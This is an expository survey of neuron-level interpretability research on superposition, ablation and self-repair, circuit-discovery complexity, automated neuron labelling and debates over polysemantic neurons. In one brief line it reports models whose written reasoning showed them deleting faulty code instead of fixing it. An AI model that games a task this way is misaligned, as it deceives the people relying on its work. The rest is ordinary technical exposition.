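Neurons also don't act independently. Suppose a network gives a certain answer whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, and both are active now. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so an analyst who tests neurons one at a time will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would change the answer. To be sure of catching every such case, the analyst would have to test every possible set of neurons. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ such sets, and for Qwen3-32B that number has almost half a million digits.

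Qin (2026) reports in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* that switching off part of a small set of critical neurons did little, but switching off the whole set made the models' predictions collapse. Models of around 70 billion parameters then scored zero on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, programming and other skills. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed this. But it is hard to tell from the collapse what the neurons do, because a computer also fails at everything when its power is cut.

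Nanda's objection to Cammarata is also about combinations. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron that recognises pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. The example is far-fetched, but it is true that correct descriptions of two individual neurons may not tell us what they do together.

### Compensation after damage

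Researchers often investigate part of a network by ablating it, which means removing its output or replacing it with something irrelevant. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that score changes when the researchers replace the layer's output with its output from other prompts and let the rest of the network run as usual.

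For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost score.

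DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which trains the network not to rely on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself sometimes breaks parts of a network, with a similar effect, but they stress that this is only a conjecture.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Their measure is

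self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Researchers found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and varied widely from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

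Layer normalisation causes some of this repair without any backup mechanism. It divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything left in the stream. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair to this effect.

Either way, a small effect after ablation is weak evidence that a part is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the layer that produces an answer in the intact model deserves the credit for it, or the layers that would have compensated, which an ablation score can't determine.

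Layers partly cancel each other even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven open model families, it averaged about −0.2 for adjacent layers. For comparison, two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length used in Llama 3.1 8B, would almost never score below −0.1. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average.

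When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it, so the relation between the two layers' directions is not just a coincidence. They interpret this as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing those that don't fit. Even if that interpretation is wrong, a feature found after layer 10 may be partly gone after layer 11. The pattern is missing from GPT-2, so people who studied only that model would not have seen it.

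### One answer, thousands of passes

All of this concerns the calculation of a single token. According to its Hugging Face page, Qwen3-32B by default writes out its reasoning before it answers. If the reasoning is 2,000 tokens long, the model runs through all 64 layers 2,000 times and produces about 3.3 billion neuron activations. Each token it samples becomes input to every later pass, so a slight change at the fiftieth token may alter a word and everything that follows.

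The same page tells users to sample tokens at random according to their probabilities and warns against always taking the most probable one. The same question can therefore lead to different reasoning each time. To find out what a neuron contributes to the final answer, an analyst has to compare many runs with the neuron intact to many runs with it altered.

People can at least read the reasoning that a model writes out. Jeffrey mentions models whose written reasoning showed that they deleted faulty code instead of fixing it. But this text consists of sampled tokens and may leave out much of the calculation that produced them.

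### Which searches are provably hard

Since nobody can test every set of neurons, researchers would like an algorithm that goes straight to the responsible ones. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how demanding that wish is. They take an MLP network M and define a circuit C as a subset of its neurons. Given an input x and a size limit u, the algorithm has to find a circuit for which

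C(x) = M(x) and |C| ≤ u

or report that there is none. C(x) is the output when only the neurons in C are working.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed circuit is quick, because it only has to be run on x. But unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can find a circuit in every case in a time that grows like a fixed power of the network's size, such as n² or n³. If the circuit has to match the model on every possible input, checking it is also hard. This version of the problem belongs to a class, Σ₂ᵖ, that is probably harder than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that match a model on a test set often fail to match it elsewhere.

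Finding a circuit remains hard even if the network is shallow or the circuit is tiny. One could in principle find a ten-neuron circuit by trying every set of ten neurons, but Qwen3-32B has about 4 × 10⁵⁵ such sets. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, or an algorithm that is only usually right, doesn't remove the difficulty either. Adolfi and colleagues prove similar results for finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output.

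Other searches are quick. Finding every neuron that is strongly active on one set of inputs and weakly active on another only requires running the model on those inputs. It is also easy to find a working circuit along with one neuron it needs. Suppose the full network gives the right output and the network with no neurons left does not. If we remove neurons one by one, in any order, some single removal must break the network. The circuit just before that removal works, and the removed neuron is essential to it. A binary search, which halves the range of possible steps with each run, can find such a removal among 1.6 million neurons in about 21 runs.

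Adolfi and colleagues call circuits of this kind quasi-minimal, though they may still contain any number of superfluous neurons. They point out that a well-known automated method, which removes components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes little, is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits rather than minimal ones. That would help explain why such methods give different circuits under different settings.

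Testing whether neurons back each other up is feasible if there are only a few candidates. Removing every possible subset of 20 chosen neurons to see whether an output survives takes about a million runs (2²⁰), however many other neurons the network has.

These proofs concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is fast on every possible network, including those designed to be hard to analyse, but the networks that gradient descent produces may be easier. Engineers routinely solve large practical cases of some other NP-complete problems, such as the satisfiability problem of logic. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating certain circuit searches into satisfiability problems to try existing satisfiability software on them. They leave open whether accepting an approximately right output would make the search easier. Their proofs cover MLPs, which are only part of a transformer.

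Adolfi and colleagues concede that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that don't reproduce the model's behaviour. This evidence isn't decisive, since a search could also fail because it divides the network into the wrong parts.

### How the unit sets the cost

Each neuron in Qwen3-32B has 15,360 weights, 5,120 for each of the two quantities it multiplies and 5,120 for the vector it adds to the residual stream. The neurons account for about 25 billion of the model's parameters. An analyst who describes neurons instead of single weights therefore has 15,360 times fewer parts to deal with in the MLP blocks, and loses no information, because a neuron does exactly what its weights do together.

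Larger units take even less work to analyse, but they can hide important details. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers, leaving only a few dozen parts, and admitted that this was probably too coarse. They wrote that the correct unit was still unclear, and that research on directions in activation space had not yet shown how to group neurons into a smaller graph.

The number of interactions matters even more than the number of parts. If each of 1.6 million units can affect all the others, there are 1.3 trillion pairs to consider. If each has only 50 partners, there are 41 million. On a single prompt, the analyst needs to consider only the units that contribute to the answer, and 100 such units make 4,950 pairs. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features from sparse autoencoders,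 which are second networks trained to rewrite activations. Using neurons would spare analysts from training a second network and avoid the errors it introduces.

Dividing neurons into simpler units can increase the work of analysing a network. *DUNE* (2026), a method for splitting polysemantic neurons, divides three neurons of a small Gemma model into 67 subunits, some of which have narrow themes such as cell biology or sports scores. If every neuron split at the same rate, the model would have 22 times as many units and about 500 times as many possible pairs. Splitting makes the whole network easier to analyse only if the subunits interact with far fewer other units than the neurons did.

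### Handing the work to AI agents

By 2026, researchers were using other language models for much of the labelling. *NeuronScope* (2026) has several AI agents propose and refine explanations of a neuron, and scores each explanation by how well it correlates with the neuron's activations. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue, displays machine-written labels, such as "unit test, unit mix, unit serial", for a dictionary of about 65,000 directions at one layer of Qwen3-32B.

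Machines make it practical to examine every unit individually, and perhaps every pair. A million agents, each examining one pair of neurons a second, would finish all the pairs in Qwen3-32B in about 16 days. Examining all the triples at the same rate would take them 23,000 years.

Sampling also saves labour. Cammarata estimates in a preliminary audit that about 90 percent of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A sample of a few hundred neurons is enough to estimate such a share in a model of any size, but not to find the one neuron behind a rare behaviour.

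The texts are also a sample. Neuronpedia's page for the "unit test" direction uses 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. If the direction also responds to something that occurs at random once in two million tokens on average, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of the passages contain it.

Researchers commonly check a neuron's label by testing how well it predicts when the neuron is active. In the version that *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes, GPT-4o-mini reads the passages on which a neuron is most active and writes a description. It then uses only that description to sort 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron is active and ten on which it is inactive. Guessing would get about half of them right. Across 100 random neurons from a network designed to keep few neurons active at a time, the average score was 0.866, which was 43 percent higher than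 for an ordinary network that predicted text about equally well.

A good score shows that the description carries information about when the neuron is active, but not that the neuron has a single meaning. One of the Gemma neurons that *DUNE* splits had already scored 0.93 on a test of this kind, although it responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. The test also never alters the neuron, so even a perfect score would not show that later layers use it.

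## Small networks with known answers: how features can share neurons

The Gemma neuron that responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose might combine two features or respond to a single property that nobody has recognised. There is no true list of the model's features to check against. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by making up the features and training networks with too few dimensions to give each feature its own.

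### A network that rebuilds its input

Each input to these networks is a list of n numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is a feature by definition. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. This imitates language, where most tokens have nothing to do with Martin Luther King and a feature for him would nearly always be zero. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then estimates the originals from h:

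h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction in which the network stores feature i. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, b is a list of constants called biases, and ReLU is the original transformer's nonlinear function, which turns negative numbers into zero. For a single feature j, the second formula says

x′ⱼ = ReLU((Wⱼ·W₁)x₁ + (Wⱼ·W₂)x₂ + … + (Wⱼ·Wₙ)xₙ + bⱼ)

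Here Wⱼ·Wᵢ is the overlap between two directions, which equals their cosine similarity if both have length 1. Whenever it isn't zero, feature i leaks into the estimate of feature j, and this leakage is called interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

L = sum over all inputs and features of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent 20 features in five hidden dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. With dense inputs, where the features are nearly always active, the network gave the five most important features a dimension each and ignored the other fifteen. With sparser inputs, it kept more than five by storing some of the less important ones in overlapping directions. At the highest sparsity, every feature shared its dimensions with others. A version without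 the ReLU kept exactly five features no matter how sparse the inputs were.

### Why rare features can share

A survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, works through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one hidden number. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and each is active with probability p, independently of the other. The network stores them in opposite directions, so that

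h = x₁ − x₂, x′₁ = ReLU(h), x′₂ = ReLU(−h)

If only one feature is active, both estimates are right. If both are active, they cancel, h is zero, and the network outputs zero for both. That happens with probability p² and produces two errors, so the expected error is 2p². A network that stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other has an expected error of p. Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below one half. For features active one time in a hundred, it cuts the expected error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

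The ReLU makes this possible by removing the negative number that one feature would otherwise add to the other's estimate. Without the ReLU, the best linear readout of h accounts for only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Shi and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can score badly on a feature even though the layer stores it.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes the same trade-off in terms of two kinds of interference. Alternating interference occurs when an active feature makes an inactive one look slightly active. Its frequency is proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active, but a nonlinear function can usually filter it out. Simultaneous interference occurs when both features are active, and its frequency is proportional to p² if the features are independent. The benefit of storing a feature is proportional to p, so as features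 become rarer, the harm from simultaneous interference shrinks much faster than the benefit.

How a network represents features depends on their importance as well as their sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained many networks with two features and one hidden dimension, varying the features' sparsity and the second feature's importance relative to the first. Depending on the combination, the network left out the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or used the dimension for the second feature alone. The best solution switched abruptly between these arrangements.

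### Five features in two dimensions

A network with five features and two hidden dimensions is small enough to draw its solutions on paper. When trained on dense inputs, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 percent it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

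Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If they have length 1, neighbours overlap by cos 72° = 0.309, and features that aren't neighbours overlap by cos 144° = −0.809. Suppose feature 1 is active with value 1 and the others are zero. Before the bias and the ReLU, the five estimates are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

The ReLU alone would remove the negative numbers, but features 2 and 5 would still look slightly active. A bias of −0.309 on every feature brings them down to zero. It also reduces the estimate of feature 1 to 0.691, and a feature whose true value is below 0.309 comes out as zero.

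When features 1 and 3 are both active, each gets 1 from itself and −0.809 from the other. The sum is 0.191, which the bias pushes below zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.309 from each, or 0.618, which the bias reduces to 0.309. The network's output therefore loses both active features and shows feature 2, which was inactive. When features 1 and 2 are active together, the network recovers both exactly, because the 0.309 that each adds to the other cancels the bias.

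| Active features | x′₁ | x′₂ | x′₃ | x′₄ | x′₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues obtained by training had slightly longer directions, which offset the bias. In this example, directions of length 1.2 with a bias of −0.447 would return feature 1 exactly. But when features 1 and 3 are both active, their outputs would still be zero, and the false reading for feature 2 would rise to 0.447.

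Half of the ten pairs in a pentagon fail in this way, so the arrangement is useful only if features are rarely active together. If each feature is independently active 10 percent of the time, about one in five inputs with any active feature has more than one. At 1 percent, about one in fifty does.

Overlaps are this large only because there are two dimensions. GPT-2 XL's residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and two random directions in it typically overlap by about 0.025. The number of directions that can fit in a space while staying nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The largest overlap between any two directions in a set is called the set's coherence, μ. If k features are active with values of at most 1, they can add at most kμ to the estimate of any other feature.

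A wide layer can therefore store a vast number of features as long as only a few are active at a time. The number that can be active at once depends on the method used to read them. Shi and colleagues report that reading them with a single linear map that works for every combination of k active features requires a layer whose width grows almost as fast as k². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation can work with a width roughly proportional to k.

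### Features that occur together

When features are independent, superposition works only while they rarely co-occur, which is consistent with the failure of features 1 and 3. The good result for features 1 and 2 shows that the arrangement of features matters too. Elhage and colleagues tested this by making some features always appear together. When there were enough dimensions, training put the two features in each pair at right angles, where they can't interfere. With three pairs in two dimensions, it put the features in each pair side by side. Features that never appeared together ended up in opposite directions, like the two that share one hidden number above.

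With denser inputs, the network sometimes merged the two features in a pair into one direction that represented their sum, and lost the difference between them. The merged direction is much like the word "sidewalktree" in Peng and colleagues' example. Someone looking for the network's basic units would have to decide whether this direction is one feature or two, even though the experimenters know they put in two.

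### Sharing neurons in a calculation

The hidden numbers in these networks aren't strictly neurons, because the networks apply no nonlinear function to them. The examples show that a network can store features in shared dimensions. MLP neurons also compute new features, which is harder to do when features share neurons.

Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute value of each feature, which takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. When the inputs were sparse, the trained network shared neurons among features. A neuron that served one feature would wrongly raise the output for another, a second neuron would push that output below zero, and the final ReLU would set it to zero.

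Shi and colleagues describe in detail a dispute over a later example. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It made smaller errors than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then showed that the network's design had added a linear mixture of the features to the task. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

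Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. A network trained on squared error handled only half the features. A network trained on the fourth power of the error handled all of them, using five to seven neurons for each feature and ten to twelve features for each neuron. To check that the network used these combinations of neurons, they copied the activation pattern of one feature onto the neurons of another. The largest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tried.

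Features can share neurons, but whether training produces that solution depends on the error measure. Raising errors to the fourth power penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, so ignoring any feature greatly increases the total penalty. Language models are trained with yet another measure, and these experiments don't show which solution it tends to produce.

A layer also seems limited in how much it can compute this way. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit for networks of fixed depth and precision. For certain families of logical tasks, the number of outputs such a network can compute grows roughly with the square of its width, while the number of features it can store grows exponentially. The limit applies to a design that must handle every task in the family, so a network specialised for one task may do better.

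### Mixed neurons without superposition

If a layer has more features than neurons and stores each feature as a direction, some neurons must be polysemantic. But as Barez and colleagues stressed, the presence of polysemantic neurons doesn't prove superposition.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, and the simplest example has two neurons and two features. If each feature has its own neuron, both neurons are monosemantic. Rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each feature activate both neurons with a strength of about 0.71 (in one case with a minus sign), so both neurons become polysemantic. But the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and reversing the rotation recovers the original values exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, which doesn't change when the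 whole space rotates, and require that some decoder can recover the features.

In a real MLP the nonlinear function ought to discourage such rotations, since it treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. In small networks, a neuron can still end up representing more than one feature. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, studied networks with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. The random starting weights sometimes place two features closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there for the rest of training. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random starting weights, not from a shortage of neurons.

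Neurons can also look mixed because of how researchers count their meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs that seem to have different meanings may share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to the letters "bank" will be active for both river banks and banks that make loans. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30 percent most active for more than one class of text. It reports that in GPT-2, the most active neurons for the two classes of a film-review dataset overlap by over 60 percent. Some of those shared neurons may respond to film reviews in general.

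These explanations call for different remedies. If the features are rotated, an analyst needs to find the rotation, which will give no more units than there were neurons. Incidental mixing might go away with different starting weights or a different penalty. Only superposition requires more units than the layer has neurons, and this is the main reason for training sparse autoencoders.

### Superposition and the size of models

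*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that larger models may not share dimensions less than smaller ones, even if networks share them because they are short of space. Text contains a long tail of rare but useful concepts, and a model with more room will store more of them. As evidence, the paper cites the longer dictionaries that sparse autoencoders need for larger models. This evidence is indirect because it relies on the assumption that dictionary entries correspond to features, and the paper calls the extension of its results to large models a conjecture.

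In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) tried to connect superposition with the well-established finding that larger models make smaller prediction errors. They trained toy networks like those of Elhage and colleagues on up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, and controlled the amount of superposition with a setting that shrinks or lengthens the feature vectors during training. When superposition was weak, the network stored only the most frequent features, and its error depended on how common the missing ones were. Networks with strong superposition stored all the features, and their error came from interference between them. The square of the overlap between two random directions in m dimensions averages 1/m, so doubling the width should halve this error. The experiments confirmed this except when a few features were far more frequent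 than the rest.

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters, and fitted their errors with the formula

error = C/mᵃ + constant

The measured exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that the toy model predicts. With that exponent, doubling the width removes about 47 percent of the width-dependent error.

The agreement is impressive but is little evidence about neurons. Liu and colleagues counted each vocabulary entry as a feature and measured overlaps in the final matrix, which turns the residual stream into scores. If each of GPT-2 XL's 50,257 entries has a direction in only 1,600 dimensions, many of those directions must overlap, whatever the earlier layers do. They cite an earlier model that also predicts an error proportional to 1/m, but from averaging out noise, without any superposition. They think that model applies mainly to networks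 with more capacity than needed. They also acknowledge that the layers contribute errors that their own toy model leaves out.

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain the advantage of size differently. Their toy network learns 32 tasks, some common and some rare, and the features of all the tasks are at right angles to one another. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features for which frequency multiplied by strength is greatest. A larger network therefore keeps the rare tasks that a small one loses even with unlimited training data. Larger versions of this network learn more even though it has no superposition, since no two features overlap.

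Huang and colleagues also use the word "interference", but for something that happens during training. A small network learns a little about a rare task from each example, but updates for common tasks overwrite it before the next example arrives. A wider network has already learned the common tasks well, so their updates are weak and the network keeps what it learned about the rare task.

To test this in language models, Huang and colleagues trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They mixed two invented tasks into ordinary text at controlled frequencies, and only the larger models learned the rare versions. They also measured the cosine similarity between updates from ordinary text and the direction that mattered for one of the tasks. It was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. A model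 learned worse when it saw the same number of examples in widely spaced batches, as expected if it forgets between them.

Both accounts could be right, since a model can store overlapping features and also forget rare ones during training. But because forgetting could also explain the benefits of size, those benefits are not by themselves evidence for superposition. The benefits of adding neurons are not sufficient evidence either. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) improves performance by spreading a fixed number of weights over more neurons, and attributes the gain to less interference between features. Liu and colleagues' recommendation to encourage superposition does not necessarily conflict with this, because they compare networks of the same width.

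### From toy networks to a trained neuron

The toy models prove that ordinary training can make a network store more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. They also show that we should expect superposition when features are sparse, a nonlinear function can filter out small errors, and the features that would interfere with each other seldom appear together. Before 2022, superposition was mostly a conjecture, and Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of it in a neural network.

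"Toy Models of Superposition" says "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The researchers suspected that the neat pentagons were at least partly a peculiarity of their set-up. They built its inputs from separate, sparse features, but nobody knows whether a language model's activations divide up so cleanly. In 2026, researchers still disagreed about whether real neurons show superposition at all.

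One image-model neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition would explain this well, because the two rarely appear in the same place in a picture and so are good candidates for sharing a neuron. Unlucky starting weights or a rotation would also explain it. To tell these explanations apart, an analyst would have to find the directions that represent cats and cars across the whole layer. If those directions are at right angles, the neuron alone gives no reason to believe in superposition. If they overlap, the analyst still has to show that the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions, which a list of the pictures that activate one neuron can't show.

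## What inspecting neurons one by one has shown

Most research on single neurons starts with a list of the inputs that activate a neuron, though such a list can't prove superposition. Researchers run the network on a large collection of texts or pictures, record the neuron's activation on each one, and sort the collection by activation. They look at the top twenty or so, guess what those inputs have in common, and write the guess as a short label. Then they use the label to predict how the neuron will respond to inputs they didn't use to write it, because an untested label only summarises the examples it came from.

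### How a label can go wrong

The top examples are a tiny and unusual sample of what a neuron does. If a neuron is active on 1 percent of the tokens in a collection of two million, it has 20,000 activations. The weak ones matter because a neuron's contribution to the residual stream is proportional to its activation. If the 19,980 activations below the top twenty are on average a tenth as strong, together they contribute about 100 times as much as the top twenty. Someone who labels the neuron from its top twenty examples has then looked at about 1 percent of its output.

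Bolukbasi and others also found in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the dataset. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this finding among the reasons researchers turned away from neurons.

A broad enough label will usually fit a mixed set of examples, and common tests lower its score only slightly for being too broad. Suppose that in every 1,000 passages, a neuron is active on one, and its label fits that passage and 99 others. In ordinary text, the neuron would be inactive on 99 of every 100 passages that fit the label. But in a test with ten active and ten inactive passages, like the one in *Sparse Transformer*, the label would get all the active passages and about nine of the inactive ones right, for a score of 95 percent. A harder test would include inactive passages that seem to fit the label.

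The opposite approach allows a neuron several labels. *NeuronScope* treats the passages that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups, where K can be 1, and looks for a separate description of each group. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars then doesn't need a single label that covers both. However, adding groups always makes it easier to fit the passages at hand. With twenty passages and K = 20, each passage can get its own description, and the descriptions won't help predict which new passages will activate the neuron.

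### A neuron for cats and cars

The best-known neuron in the field is 4e:55 in InceptionV1, the cat-and-car neuron. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues described it as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether these shared some subtle feature and concluded that they did not. Their evidence was feature visualisation, which starts with an image of random noise and adjusts it, using the same calculus that trains networks, until the neuron is strongly active. The resulting images contained eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

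Feature visualisation, like lists of top examples, shows what activates a neuron most and leaves out what activates it only a little. But Olah and colleagues had another reason to suspect arbitrary mixing. They had found a neuron that seemed to detect only cars, and the next layer spread its signal over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. If the network already had a clean car detector, it was odd for it to mix cars with dogs one layer later, and superposition offered an explanation.

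### GPT-4 labels GPT-2

GPT-2 XL has hundreds of thousands of neurons, too many to inspect by hand, so in 2023 Bills and others at OpenAI, including Cammarata, used GPT-4 to explain them. For each neuron, GPT-4 was given passages marked with the neuron's activation on each token and wrote an explanation. A second copy of GPT-4 was given only the explanation and some further passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The explanation's score was essentially the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

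For 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, the explanation scored above 0.7. A score of 0.7 means the explanation accounted for about half the variation in the neuron's activation (0.7 squared is 0.49). These tests mixed strongly activating passages with random ones. On random passages alone, only 0.2 percent of neurons scored above 0.7, which fits the concern that top examples don't show what a neuron does the rest of the time.

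A score above 0.7 is harder to get than it may sound. Imagine a label that predicts perfectly when a neuron is active but not how strongly. If the neuron is rarely active, and its activations when it is active have mean m and standard deviation s, the correlation is about

r = 1 / √(1 + (s/m)²)

The label barely passes when the spread equals the mean (r = 0.71) and fails when the spread is 1.2 times the mean (r = 0.64), even though it always correctly predicts when the neuron will be active.

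The score also didn't measure how many meanings a neuron had. The explanation "cats or the fronts of cars" could have scored very well for a neuron that responded to exactly those two things. A low score could mean that the neuron responded to several things, that GPT-4 had missed the one thing it responded to, or that the second copy had used a good explanation poorly. Many people nevertheless remembered the result as evidence that neurons had tangled meanings, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* says it reinforced that belief.

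### Starting from the concept

Sparse probing, which Gurnee and others used in the same year, starts with a property rather than a neuron, such as whether a passage is in French, and searches for neurons that track it. The researcher collects passages with and without the property and trains a linear probe to tell the two groups apart using at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe has to rely on the single neuron that separates the groups best. If one neuron does nearly as well as fifty, the network has something close to a dedicated neuron for the property.

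Gurnee and others looked for more than 100 properties in seven models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to be dedicated to one kind of context. In the early layers, they found several polysemantic neurons that together represented a property none of them represented alone, and they interpreted this as superposition.

A probe can find a good French neuron, but it tests the neuron only on the passages the researcher collected. If none of them contain chemical formulas, the probe won't show whether the neuron also responds to them. Probing also can't estimate what share of neurons is clean, because it only finds neurons for properties someone thought to test. By the end of 2023, researchers had good examples of clean neurons and of apparently mixed ones, and an automated survey in which 98.3 percent of neurons had failed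 for reasons nobody could tell apart.

### The V-shape rereading

Interest in neurons was already returning by January 2026, as in the work of Arora and colleagues. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026 and revised on 30 October, went much further by disputing the evidence for mixed neurons, including evidence he had helped to produce.

He began with the cat-and-car neuron. thezvi's commentary *I Can See Everything* quotes him describing how he opened the grid of pictures and spent a few seconds wondering "what one thing this might be". He decided it was a V shape. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does a car seen from the front at an angle. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit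 it. Hindustan Times adds that a fox's face activates it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

These extra cases are the best part of the argument, because a label that mentions only cats and cars would not lead us to expect a response to a pool table, whereas "V shape" would. The dobermann is evidence against the neuron detecting animal faces in general, since such a neuron should have responded to it. Cammarata also reports more than a hundred "pose" neurons in InceptionV1, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share. If he is right, the neurons that seemed to mix cars with dogs in 2020 may have been detecting which way an object was facing.

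But the neuron may detect more than a shared shape. According to Head Topics, the revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature. If a cat's face activates it much more than a plain V does, the label "V shape" is correct but incomplete. The V shape also has to account for the furry legs that feature visualisation produced in 2020. An experimenter could settle much of this by showing the network drawings of plain Vs at many angles, cats with rounded faces and cars from the side, and measuring how much of the activation each part of the description explains.

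IBTimes UK reports that Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

### A last layer that became legible

InceptionV1's last layer had seemed even worse than 4e:55, since almost none of its neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made them look more incoherent than they were. In versions with the same model size and training data but later architectural improvements, he finds that 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Engineers introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn better, without trying to make them legible.

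This is stronger evidence than the reinterpretation of one neuron, because it compares networks that differ in a known way. If neurons were mixed simply because the network had more concepts than neurons, the mixing should have remained, since the network's size and training pictures hadn't changed. The result doesn't rule out superposition in the original network, where the poor architecture may have left later layers with less usable capacity. It is also weak evidence about language models, which have a different design and must represent a far greater variety of things.

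### Recursive generalization

Cammarata has an alternative explanation for mixed neurons, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing starts to detect related things, and can then extend to things related to those. His example is a neuron in a language model that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic.

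He contrasts recursive generalization with superposition. If superposition were the reason a neuron has several meanings, an analyst who knew one of them could infer almost nothing about the others, and would have to untangle the whole layer before studying any of it. Under recursive generalization, the meanings a neuron groups together are a clue to what the network treats as similar.

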